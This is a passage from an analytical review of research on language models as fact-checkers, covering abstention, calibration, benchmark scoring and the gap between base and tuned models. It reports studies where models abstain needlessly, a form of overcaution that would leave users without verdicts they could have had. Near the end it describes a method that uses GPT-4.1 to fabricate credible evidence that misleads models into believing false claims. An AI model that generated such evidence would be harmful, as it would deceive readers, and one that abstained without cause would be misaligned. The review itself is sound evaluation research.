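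Some of these abstentions came from the program's rules rather than a model. One claim says that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single judges refuted the claim. In the version with the 27B model in every role, the proposers and the auditor also agreed that the figures refuted it. The procedure still abstained, because a rule required the claim to state the period under comparison and it didn't. The other five versions also abstained.

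The choice of auditor mattered much more than the choice of proposers. Versions with the same auditor had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims. When the 9B model proposed the quotations, a 9B auditor accepted 106 findings in support of claims, while a 27B auditor accepted only 68. The 27B model was thus as cautious about accepting support in this role as it had been as a judge.

The procedure was more useful as a check on a judge. Its verdict replaced the judge's, but when it abstained, the judge's verdict stood, so abstentions used computing time but lost no correct verdicts. The 9B judge with the 9B procedure reached 195, almost the same as the vote of five, and used slightly more computation. Both gains are about 3 points and only just distinguishable from chance.

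The largest gain, 10 points, came from pairing the cautious 27B judge with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor. This raised its score to 186, which the 9B judge had reached alone in a single reading. Each version of the procedure also overturned between six and eight correct verdicts.

### Caution when the evidence is missing

A cautious model might still be useful if it abstained mainly when it should. Pavlíček and colleagues also ran two judges and two versions of the procedure on packets with the annotators' evidence removed, and these still gave firm verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. The table compares how often they abstained without that evidence and how often they abstained needlessly with it.

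| Method | Abstained without the annotators' evidence | Abstained needlessly with it |
|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 86% | 24% |
| 27B judge | 93% | 44% |
| Procedure, 9B in every role | 86% | 38% |
| Procedure, 9B proposers and 27B auditor | 91% | 44% |

Replacing the 9B judge with the 27B judge adds 7 points to the first column and 21 to the second. The larger model decided less often in both situations and was no better at telling them apart.

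Between 63% and 81% of the firm verdicts given without the annotators' evidence matched the correct label. But a procedure that checks quotations can still go badly wrong. In one case, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One leftover passage, about an unrelated story, attributed a statement to a prank website called React 365. Both 9B proposers quoted this as refuting the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the program's verdict was "refuted". The quotation was genuine, but its only connection to the claim was the number 365. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

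### Accuracy on the claims a model chooses to answer

A model given no evidence must judge a claim from what it learned in training, or withhold a verdict if that isn't enough. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models this way on 61,514 claims, in 30 languages, that fact-checkers had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models were asked to answer "true", "false" or, if they couldn't decide, "no verdict". The study counted partly false and misleading claims as false.

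GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. The accuracy figure must count only the claims it judged, because those were just 57.0% of the total. Multiplying accuracy by the share of claims judged gives the percentage of all claims that a model judged correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on decided claims | No verdict | Correct per 100 claims | Wrong per 100 claims |
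|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 43.0% | 41.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.4% | 16.6% | 57.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% | 40.6 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% | 33.8 | 29.5 |

By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 15 more correct verdicts per hundred than GPT-4o, but also about 17 more wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Llama 3.1 8B on both counts, so it is the better alternative to GPT-4o. Choosing GPT-4o over GPT-3.5 Turbo means getting 16 fewer correct verdicts per hundred and 10 fewer wrong ones, nearly the same trade-off as between the two Qwen judges.

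A model that abstained often was not necessarily accurate when it did give a verdict. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral withheld far more verdicts than Llama 3.1 8B, but the verdicts they gave were less accurate. Saju and colleagues compare the scores with a chance level of 50%, but a program that always answered "false" would very likely score higher than that, as it would on AVeriTeC.

Saju and colleagues call the missing verdicts refusals, but the prompt offered "no verdict" as an answer, so "abstentions" is more accurate. Many of GPT-4o's abstentions look sensible. The paper prints a sample of six items with all the models' answers. GPT-4o judged only one, the claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory, which it correctly called false. It gave no verdict on the false claim that an Indonesian shop chain was giving away 6,000 coupons to help fight COVID-19, while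 the other four models called that claim true. Another item, "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration", isn't a claim, and none of the models judged it.

Other results suggest that the models did not reliably abstain where they were weakest. All five were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. When GPT-4o gave a verdict, for example, it was right on 65% of the factual claims and 79% of the opinions. But Saju and colleagues found no consistent difference in how often the models abstained on the two kinds. A model that abstained more when it was more likely to be wrong would have done so more often on the factual claims.

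Saju and colleagues also collected 3,033 newer claims from August 2024 to February 2025. On these, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose to 51.6%, and GPT-3.5's doubled to 34.7%. They suggest that the models may have recognised that they lacked newer information. But GPT-4o still gave verdicts on 917 of the 1,970 claims about events after its training data ended.

It was right on 83.5% of those 917 claims, better than its score on the main collection. Saju and colleagues point out that developers may have updated the model after its official cutoff date, and that models can judge claims by their wording and plausibility. A tendency to answer "false" would also raise the score if most of the claims were false. Under any of these explanations, it would be unsafe to rely on the verdicts when a true story sounds implausible.

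### When a debate makes a model neutral

The form in which a model receives the evidence can also make it needlessly cautious. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built DebateCV, a system in which one model argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a third, the moderator, reads the debate and gives the verdict. They tested it on 500 AVeriTeC claims, with Llama 3.1 8B as the moderator and evidence from an automatic search. The last two columns show how often the moderator gave each neutral label to claims that deserved a different one.

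| Llama 3.1 8B working as | Accuracy | Wrongly "not enough evidence" | Wrongly "conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact-checker | 45.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| An untrained moderator | 53.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| A trained moderator | 72.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Adding a debate made the model more accurate overall but doubled both kinds of needless neutrality. He and colleagues suggest that the moderator tended to avoid contradicting either debater. A simpler possible explanation is that a debate makes the evidence for every claim look conflicting, because one side has to argue against even an obvious truth.

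A neutral verdict was sometimes right. One claim said that Daniel Andrews, the premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. A single model judged it false because Andrews had no plans to change his approach to China, which doesn't rule out a sale. In the debate, both sides relied on inference, and the untrained moderator correctly answered "not enough evidence".

He and colleagues trained the moderator on debates about 3,068 other AVeriTeC claims. They first trained it on cases it had judged correctly, then taught it to prefer corrected verdicts to its own mistakes. This nearly eliminated the needless neutral verdicts, but they don't report how many justified ones it still gave.

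A test without any evidence gives reason for doubt. In that test, a humble moderator would abstain on nearly every claim and score badly, because few AVeriTeC claims are labelled "not enough evidence". The trained moderator scored 65.0%, against 46.0% for the untrained one, so it must have given many firm verdicts. Some may have been well founded, since the debaters could still argue from memory. But about three in five AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so a model could get close to 65% just by learning that "refuted" is the most common answer.

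### A competition that did not reward abstention

The systems in the second public competition on AVeriTeC claims had the opposite fault. Each system had to use openly available models, run on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and return a verdict with evidence within a minute (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). There were seven entries, and team CTU AIC won with a score of 33.17%.

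The scoring helps explain both the winner's low total and the scores of 0.1 or less on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), one entrant's account of its system, explains that a correct label earned credit only if the system's evidence matched the annotators' closely enough. If the scores for individual labels followed the same rule, scores this low may partly reflect failed searches, and the fair comparison is with the winner's 0.33, not a perfect score of 1.

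The rule also gave developers little reason to build in caution. A system whose search had failed got no credit for abstaining, because its evidence didn't match, and no penalty for guessing. Abstaining was the right answer for few of the claims anyway, so a team could do well with a system that almost never abstained.

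## Why do models without instruction tuning fail the test?

LiveFact credits a verdict only if a program can find it in the model's output, so some models score poorly regardless of how well they judge the news. Xu and colleagues tested six base models, which have learned only to continue text. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.1% over LiveFact's twelve scores (accuracy and macro-F1, under two answer keys, on three dates), while the instruction-tuned version averaged 50.0%.

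### What the prompt asks for

The prompt gives the model the role of a fact-checking expert, along with the claim, the background note and the headlines. It ends with instructions to start the reply with REAL, FAKE or AMBIGUOUS in double square brackets and not to "think too much". Most models can write up to 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. A program then looks for the label and compares it with the answer key. If the program finds no label, the model gets no credit for that claim, even if it wrote in plain English that the story is false.

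An instruction-tuned model has been trained on many requests followed by suitable responses, so it is likely to respond with a label. A base model has been trained mostly on web pages, books and other documents, where the text after a list of headlines and an instruction could be another headline, a second instruction or the next exercise on a worksheet. According to Xu and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 8B base model often added more context or unrelated text where the label should have been.

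They blame the Llama base models' low scores on this failure to follow the format, but the scores point to two different failures, only one of which is about format.

### Answering "real" to everything

Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model, scores exactly the same as a program that prints "real" for every claim. Such a program's accuracy is the share of claims that the key marks as real. Three days before the headline, the Inference key marks 346 of the 4,392 claims as real, which gives an accuracy of 7.88%.

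Macro-F1 takes one more step. Precision for "real" is also 0.0788, and recall is 1, because the program never misses a real claim. The F1 for that label is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.0788 \times 1}{0.0788 + 1} = 0.146$$

F1 is zero for the other two labels, so the average over the three is 0.0487, or 4.87%. The same calculation for the other dates and the other key gives:

| Answer key | Claims marked real | Accuracy of always "real" | Macro-F1 of always "real" |
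|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, all dates | 1,468 | 33.42 | 16.70 |
| Inference, three days before | 346 | 7.88 | 4.87 |
| Inference, day of the headline | 1,404 | 31.97 | 16.15 |
| Inference, three days after | 1,460 | 33.24 | 16.63 |

All twelve of Llama 3.2 3B's scores match these figures to two decimal places. The average printed beside them, 22.76, should be 21.76. Always answering "fake" would have scored 33.04% under the Classification key and 7.92% on the earliest Inference set, so the label the model repeated cannot have been "fake".

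Two other Llama base models did almost the same. Llama 3.2 1B differed from the constant answer by a handful of claims. Llama 3.1 70B, more than twenty times the size of the 3B model, got one more claim right than the constant answer on the day of the headline. The gap was a little larger on the earliest evidence set, where it matched the Classification key on 59 more claims than the constant answer did.

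The claim and the headlines had almost no effect on the labels these three models gave. This isn't a format problem in the usual sense, since the program found a label in practically every output. Xu and colleagues suggest that a base model in this position falls back on whichever word was most common in its training text. Another possible explanation is the order of the permitted labels in the prompt. REAL comes first, so a model that merely repeated the list would get a "real" verdict if the program took the first label it found. Reading a few dozen raw outputs would probably show which explanation is right.

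### Producing no readable verdict

The Llama 3.1 8B base model failed differently. Xu and colleagues cannot be right that it gave every claim the same label, because doing so would have been correct on about a third of the claims under the Classification key. The model was correct on 3.1% of them three days after the headline.

Most of the model's outputs must have contained no label, because a model that always produced one could hardly score so low. It would have to avoid the right answer almost every time, which takes as much knowledge as finding it. The model was right on 137 claims. If its readable verdicts were as accurate as random guesses among three labels, it gave about 410 of them, or 9% of the claims, and fewer if they were more accurate.

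The model did better with less evidence. It matched the Classification key on 522 claims with the earliest set, nearly four times as many as with the last. More headlines should make a verdict easier, so the number of readable verdicts probably fell. Each evidence set includes the previous one, so by the last date the model was continuing a longer run of headlines, and the most natural continuation may be another headline rather than a verdict.

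Forcing Llama 3.1 8B to choose one of the three labels would eliminate the missing answers, but it might produce another model that always answers "real".

### Base models that pass

Two base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family can do this task without instruction tuning. The table compares them with their tuned counterparts. A hybrid model is a tuned model that can either answer at once or think first.

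| Model | Training | Average of twelve scores | Inference accuracy, three days before | Inference accuracy, three days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 61.1 | 83.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hybrid | 63.6 | 60.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Base | 53.9 | 76.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hybrid | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 69.5 | 64.6 | 76.8 |
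| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 50.0 | 78.7 | 50.1 |
| Always "real" | | 21.8 | 7.9 | 33.2 |
| Always "ambiguous" | | 30.9 | 84.2 | 33.9 |

Qwen3-8B-Base beats the tuned Llama model of the same size by 11 points. It scored 83.1% before the headline, which is close to the score for always answering "ambiguous". But its macro-F1 on that set was 64.5, against 30.5 for the constant answer, so it wasn't giving the same answer every time. No model that Xu and colleagues tested had a higher macro-F1 on that set, including GPT-5.2, which had 64.2.

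The method used earlier to put limits on the tuned models' abstention also works here. Qwen3-8B-Base abstained on at least 80% of the unsettled claims before the headline and at most 55% of the settled ones afterwards. It abstained less once it had evidence, as epistemic humility requires. The tuned version abstained on at least 53% before the headline and at most 46% afterwards. It was more accurate than the base model after the headline but much less accurate before it.

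This result is weaker evidence because the same twelve figures also appear, evidently by mistake, under another model's name in the contamination experiment. But the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base are not duplicated, and it too produced readable labels and often abstained before the event.

It is unclear why the Qwen base models comply and the Llama ones don't. Xu and colleagues guess that Qwen's training text contained richer and more structured reasoning. It may also have contained many questions and instructions with answers, in which case the Qwen "base" models had already seen much of what instruction tuning teaches.

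### Running out of room to think

The worst score in the table, an average of 1.3%, belongs to a tuned model, the hybrid Qwen3-30B-A3B. Three days after the headline, it was right on three claims out of 4,392. Xu and colleagues suspect that their prompt did not match the model's template. Their token counts suggest, more specifically, that the model started in thinking mode and hit the 128-token limit before it reached a label. It used about 50 more tokens per claim than the Instruct version, and more than any other Qwen model in the test. Two other hybrids, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, answered normally, so the settings may have turned thinking off only for those two.

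Xu and colleagues don't report rerunning that model with a higher limit, though they did rerun three reasoning models after raising the limit from 128 tokens to 1,024.

| Model | Average, 128 tokens | Average, 1,024 tokens | Inference accuracy three days after, 128 tokens | Inference accuracy three days after, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1 | 72.1 | 19.5 | 81.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25.8 | 57.1 | 23.3 | 67.3 |
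| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.8 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 54.1 |

The paper's example uses the claim that one student had escaped while authorities searched for 24 other girls abducted from a college in Nigeria's Kebbi state. Qwen3-235B gave its label first, then a short justification. Despite the instruction not to think too much, Kimi was still working through the problem when it ran out of tokens.

With the low limit, gpt-oss-120b scored lower on average than a program that always answers "ambiguous". By the earlier estimate for missing answers, it gave a readable verdict on only about three claims in ten. With the higher limit, it nearly matched the best model in the study, although neither its training nor the claims had changed. Raising the limit also increased Kimi's running time from 15 hours to 61 and its cost from $5.43 to $12.53. The longer running time matters to a newsroom that wants a verdict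 while the story is breaking.

The reasoning models thus got a second test, suited to the way they work. The base models did not, although suitable tests exist.

### Worked examples

The simplest remedy is to show the base model solved examples. The prompt could give five claims, each with its headlines and "Verdict:" followed by the right label, and then the claim being tested, followed by "Verdict:" with no label. The model no longer has to follow an instruction, because the most likely continuation of the pattern is a label.

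People first used language models for such tasks by putting examples in the prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they did this because early models had no instruction tuning and worked only as autocomplete.

The method still seems to be good practice. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of testing 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, and three larger ones, on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They preferred methods whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above random guessing and ranked the models consistently. Using five worked examples and several wordings of each prompt helped throughout. LiveFact, by contrast, uses one standard prompt and no examples.

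However, five solved LiveFact claims would also show the model how much evidence the reviewers required before they called a claim real or fake. A fair comparison would have to give the same examples to the tuned models, which don't always benefit from them. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an F1 of 0.75 at spotting extremely partisan articles when given one example per label, and 0.59 when given ten.

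### Comparing the probabilities of the labels

A tester can also skip the written answer. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a program can read off how probable "real", "fake" and "ambiguous" are after the prompt and take the highest. For a label $a$ made of tokens $a^1, a^2, \ldots$ that follow a prompt $x$, the score is

$$\ell(a) = \sum_j \log P(a^j \mid x, a^{<j})$$

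where $a^{<j}$ stands for the label's earlier tokens. Every claim then gets a verdict, and nothing depends on brackets or token limits. The textbook describes this as the more common way to test models that have only been pretrained, while testers usually compare a tuned model's written answer with the key.

It would not by itself stop a model from always preferring "real". For that, Qian and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts $\log P(a)$, the log of the label's probability without the question. In an invented example, a model that has seen a claim and its headlines gives "real" a probability of 30%, "fake" 12% and "ambiguous" 3%, so the uncorrected verdict is "real". Without any claim, it gives them 40%, 6% and 3%. The claim and headlines lowered the probability of "real" and doubled that of "fake", so the corrected verdict is "fake". Applying this correction to Llama 3.2 3B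 could show whether its preference for "real" concealed some influence from the headlines.

Label probabilities are not always a more accurate measure of a model's ability than its written answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares the two scoring methods on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by written answers, so the choice of method determines which model ranks higher. Scoring by probabilities also requires access to them, which the interfaces for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not provide.

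Even among base models, the ranking can depend on such choices. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, trained on different collections of text, in two reasonable ways. The two methods differed in the form of the question, the measure and the averaging, and the second largely reversed the ranking from the first.

### Judging a claim by how surprising it is

An approach that suits a pure text-continuer even better leaves out the labels and asks how well the claim itself fits. The usual measure is *perplexity*. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_T$, each one based on the tokens before it, then

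$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[T]{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T}}$$

Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. Perplexity-based fact-checking assumes that a model trained on a wide range of text should assign lower perplexity to a true statement than to a false one, particularly if the evidence comes before the statement.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested a version of this that supplies no evidence on 95 base and instruction-tuned models. They took 88,910 multiple-choice questions, had a language model turn every option into a statement, and counted how often the correct statement had the lowest perplexity. They also prompted the models with the questions directly. For base models, they ended the prompt with the unfinished sentence "the correct answer is:", which a model that only continues text can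 complete.

Instruction tuning barely changed how well the models ranked statements, but it clearly improved their answers to questions. Small models often did better at ranking than at answering, and large ones did much better at answering. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly strengthens the link between the probabilities a model assigns to statements and the answers it gives, and does less to change the probabilities themselves. If that holds for news, the Llama base models may have been better at telling real claims from fake ones than their labels suggest.

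The evidence for this is indirect. The perplexities of a model's first and second choices were usually almost equal, so the ranking is imprecise and could miss real gains in knowledge. Perplexity also depends on style. LiveFact's fake claims read like news, and a model may assign lower perplexity to an ordinary-sounding false claim than to a strange true one. Perplexity can also be used to pick the likeliest of several statements, but no particular value means "undecided". A tester would have to choose two cut-offs, count anything between them as an abstention, and use labelled claims to choose them well.

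### Constraining the output

A program can also let the model write freely and then permit only the valid labels as its final token. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Because of a fault in the study's scoring program, five small instruction-tuned models appeared to drop from an average of 80% to 14% on four-option science questions when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Guessing would be expected to score 25%.

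The scoring program accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter, but the models put their letter inside a sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same replies with a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the average rose to 76%. When they instead added a cue for the final answer and allowed only A, B, C or D to follow, the average was 81%. The cue worked better mainly because one model repeated itself until it reached its token limit, so the search program couldn't find a clear answer.

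For LiveFact, this would yield usable verdicts from the reasoning models and the hybrid Qwen with little effort. It would also ensure that the base models always answer, but their verdicts could still be arbitrary, so it would need to be combined with worked examples or the correction for bias toward one label.

### Training a base model for the task

Maggini and colleagues went further and trained models specifically to recognise fake news. They added a component that outputs a class directly, so a model can't fail by writing something else. One of their models was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which got 3% of LiveFact's claims right. After training, it did about as well as the instruction-tuned version:

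| Dataset | Base, F1 | Instruction-tuned, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English news shared on Twitter | 0.945 | 0.869 |
| Spanish articles | 0.801 | 0.823 |
| Brazilian Portuguese articles | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Average | 0.907 | 0.889 |

The base model's lead comes entirely from the English set. These tests gave the models no evidence, so they learned from up to 18,556 labelled examples to recognise fake news by its wording and by what they already knew. This is much easier to learn than when to abstain. But the result does show that a base model can have what it needs for a classification task and still fail when prompted for the answer.

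Maggini and colleagues also had format trouble with tuned models. They dropped Mistral-7B because it mostly ignored their template. Its larger relative Mistral-Nemo, when asked to reason step by step about Spanish articles, correctly classified 17% of a set that was half true and half fake. They attributed this method's weak results mainly to the models' limited training in some languages, but a model that knew no Spanish could get 50% by guessing. Many of the outputs were probably unreadable, and the researchers counted unreadable outputs as wrong.

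### Obedience and judgement

Xu and colleagues call instruction tuning "non-negotiable" for reliable automated fact-checking. This is mostly sound advice for someone who wants to type in a prompt and get a label back, although tuning wasn't enough for the hybrid Qwen, and Qwen3-8B-Base didn't need it.

They also conclude from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score of 50.0% that the base model already had the knowledge and needed tuning to make it accessible. That may be true, and it fits the results from Bondielli and colleagues. But the tuned model has had extra training, so its score doesn't show how much of its skill was there before. The base model's 5.1% doesn't show that the skill was missing, either. The two scores establish only that the tuned version supplies a label on request and the base version usually doesn't.

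The same problem affects measures of humility. A model that answers "real" to everything overcommits on every unsettled claim, and by LiveFact's reasoning gap, Llama 3.2 3B (−25.5 points) is more overconfident than Llama 3.3 70B (−21.2). Xu and colleagues rightly treat the two cases as different. Llama 3.3 70B responds to the evidence once it arrives, so its early verdicts reflect a poor sense of when evidence is sufficient. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same verdict whatever the evidence was, so its verdicts don't show whether it recognized that evidence was lacking.

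This would be cheap to test. A full run of Llama 3.1 8B cost Xu and colleagues $0.67, and five worked examples would make each prompt perhaps six times as long. The test would score the three labels by probability, with and without the correction, for both the base and tuned versions. That would separate the ability to assess headlines from the tendency to answer when prompted. In the meantime, a benchmark can help readers distinguish the two by reporting, alongside accuracy, how many outputs contained a readable label and how often each label appeared. Readers could have used those two figures to spot both Llama failures without any algebra.

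## How does training shape a model's readiness to say it does not know?

A base model's written answers can be useless even when the probabilities behind them are informative. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.1% on LiveFact, but it scores 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when a program reads off the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. Those probabilities also indicate how sure the model is, though later training tends to make them less reliable. Later training also changes how often a model abstains, sometimes for the better.

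Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where abstaining means replying "I don't know" or something similar. Some of this evidence applies to verdicts on news claims better than the rest.

### Calibration before tuning

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matched how often they were right. A year later, OpenAI reported that training after the base stage had made GPT-4's calibration worse.

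Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model should be calibrated although nobody trains it to be. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answers to a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could predict its training text better by lowering its confidence on such questions, and training should find an improvement that simple. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. Their explanation also assumes that training finds these adjustments, which is plausible.

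The explanation holds only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by asking each question many times and grouping the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the explanation, because a model can't easily predict which answer a chain of reasoning will produce. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format.

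A calibrated model isn't necessarily humble. Even if it accurately gives "real" 40%, "fake" 35% and "ambiguous" 25%, a program that takes the most likely label will print "real". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibrated base model must state some falsehoods. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result concerns facts the model must recall, so it applies much more to verdicts from memory than to verdicts on headlines in the prompt.

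### How tuning raises confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offers the cleanest recent comparison, testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. It ran each tuned version twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format that marks text as the user's or the assistant's.

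They measured *expected calibration error*. A program sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group and $N$ is the total number of answers. The table gives the error in percentage points.

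| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format | Error, base | Error, tuned, plain prompt | Error, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
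| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. The average error rose from 6 points to 22, and most of the rise came from the training itself rather than the chat format. The size of the effect varies a lot, from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's error of 42 points is the same as the share of questions it got wrong, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes scoring all four options of each question, but figures this high only make sense if they cover the chosen option alone.)

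Several explanations are possible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, which score answers during tuning, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not the answers are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests more generally that training improves whatever developers measure, and they rarely measure calibration.

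A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed tuned models a question with one option already chosen, either by the model itself in an earlier reply or by the user as a suggestion. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer looked like the model's own. Calibration was better when the answer seemed to come from the user, and they recommend presenting answers that way.

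But their test exaggerates the benefit, because they showed each model all four options in turn. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the score. A fact-checking model that is right four times in five has much less to gain and might become underconfident.

How well stated confidence matches accuracy also depends on the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher. On easier tasks, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than the probabilities. These tasks included MNLI, a set of textual entailment problems, which are much closer to judging a claim against evidence than exam questions are. The extreme overconfidence on MMLU-Pro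 may therefore be a poor guide to verdicts on clear evidence, and a better guide to verdicts on claims the model finds hard.

Tuning may also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording questions changed the answers of Llama 2's tuned chat version more than those of its base version.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a base model's confidence could stand in for the tuned model's, using five Qwen3 models and five sets of questions. The base models' confidence was a poorer guide than a simpler measure, how often the tuned model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. This doesn't contradict the results above, because a base model's confidence can be well calibrated for its own answers and still be a poor guide to whether another model's answers are correct.

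### Believing what the prompt supplies

Instruction tuning teaches a model to use what the user gives it. A fact-checker needs this when the evidence is sound, but it's a weakness when the evidence is false.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested models on 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a false document. One question asks which state was the first in the United States. The correct option is Delaware, but the document's answer is Virginia, on the grounds that the Jamestown colony dates from 1607. For the questions each model answered correctly without the document, they counted how often it switched to the document's answer after reading it.

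The researchers placed the document in the same message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message that seemed to come from the assistant. Base models have no chat format, so they marked the roles with their own labels. The table averages the results over the three sources of questions.

| Model | Same message, base | Same message, tuned | Separate user message, base | Separate user message, tuned | Assistant message, base | Assistant message, tuned |
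|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 62% | 54% | 71% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 75% | 50% | 81% | 62% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 65% | 55% | 71% | 66% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 55% | 56% | 77% | 62% | 74% |

Han and colleagues emphasise that tuning changed whom the models believe. All the base models were most easily misled by the assistant's message, while three of the four tuned models were most easily misled by the user's. The table also shows that tuning made three of the four models easier to mislead wherever the document appeared, and that only Llama 3 came to trust the assistant's message less.

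Calling this gullibility is a little unfair. The prompt told the models to pick an option "based on the document", so a tuned model that chose Virginia was following instructions. The base models may have followed the document less often partly because they were worse at following instructions. The models also couldn't abstain, so the experiment can't show whether tuning made them less likely to say that a document looked wrong.

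When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to use the model's own knowledge if the document seemed incorrect, GPT-4o switched to the false answer 69% less often on one set of questions, and GPT-4o mini 20% less often. The four open models hardly changed. So some of the stronger models' deference to the document comes from the prompt.

A later paper, *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested models on claims instead of questions. GPT-4.1 wrote false claims based on real news articles, then fabricated evidence for them. One copy drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove them. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with evidence that had been through three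 rounds of this process. Llama 3 8B's average rose from 2.00 to 3.39.

Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so it would probably fool many readers too. A model asked to judge a claim on the evidence provided should give a high rating when credible passages support it. The low ratings without evidence are arguably stranger, because an undecided model would answer 3. Since the test contains only false claims, there is no way to tell whether the models recognised falsehoods or were sceptical of everything.

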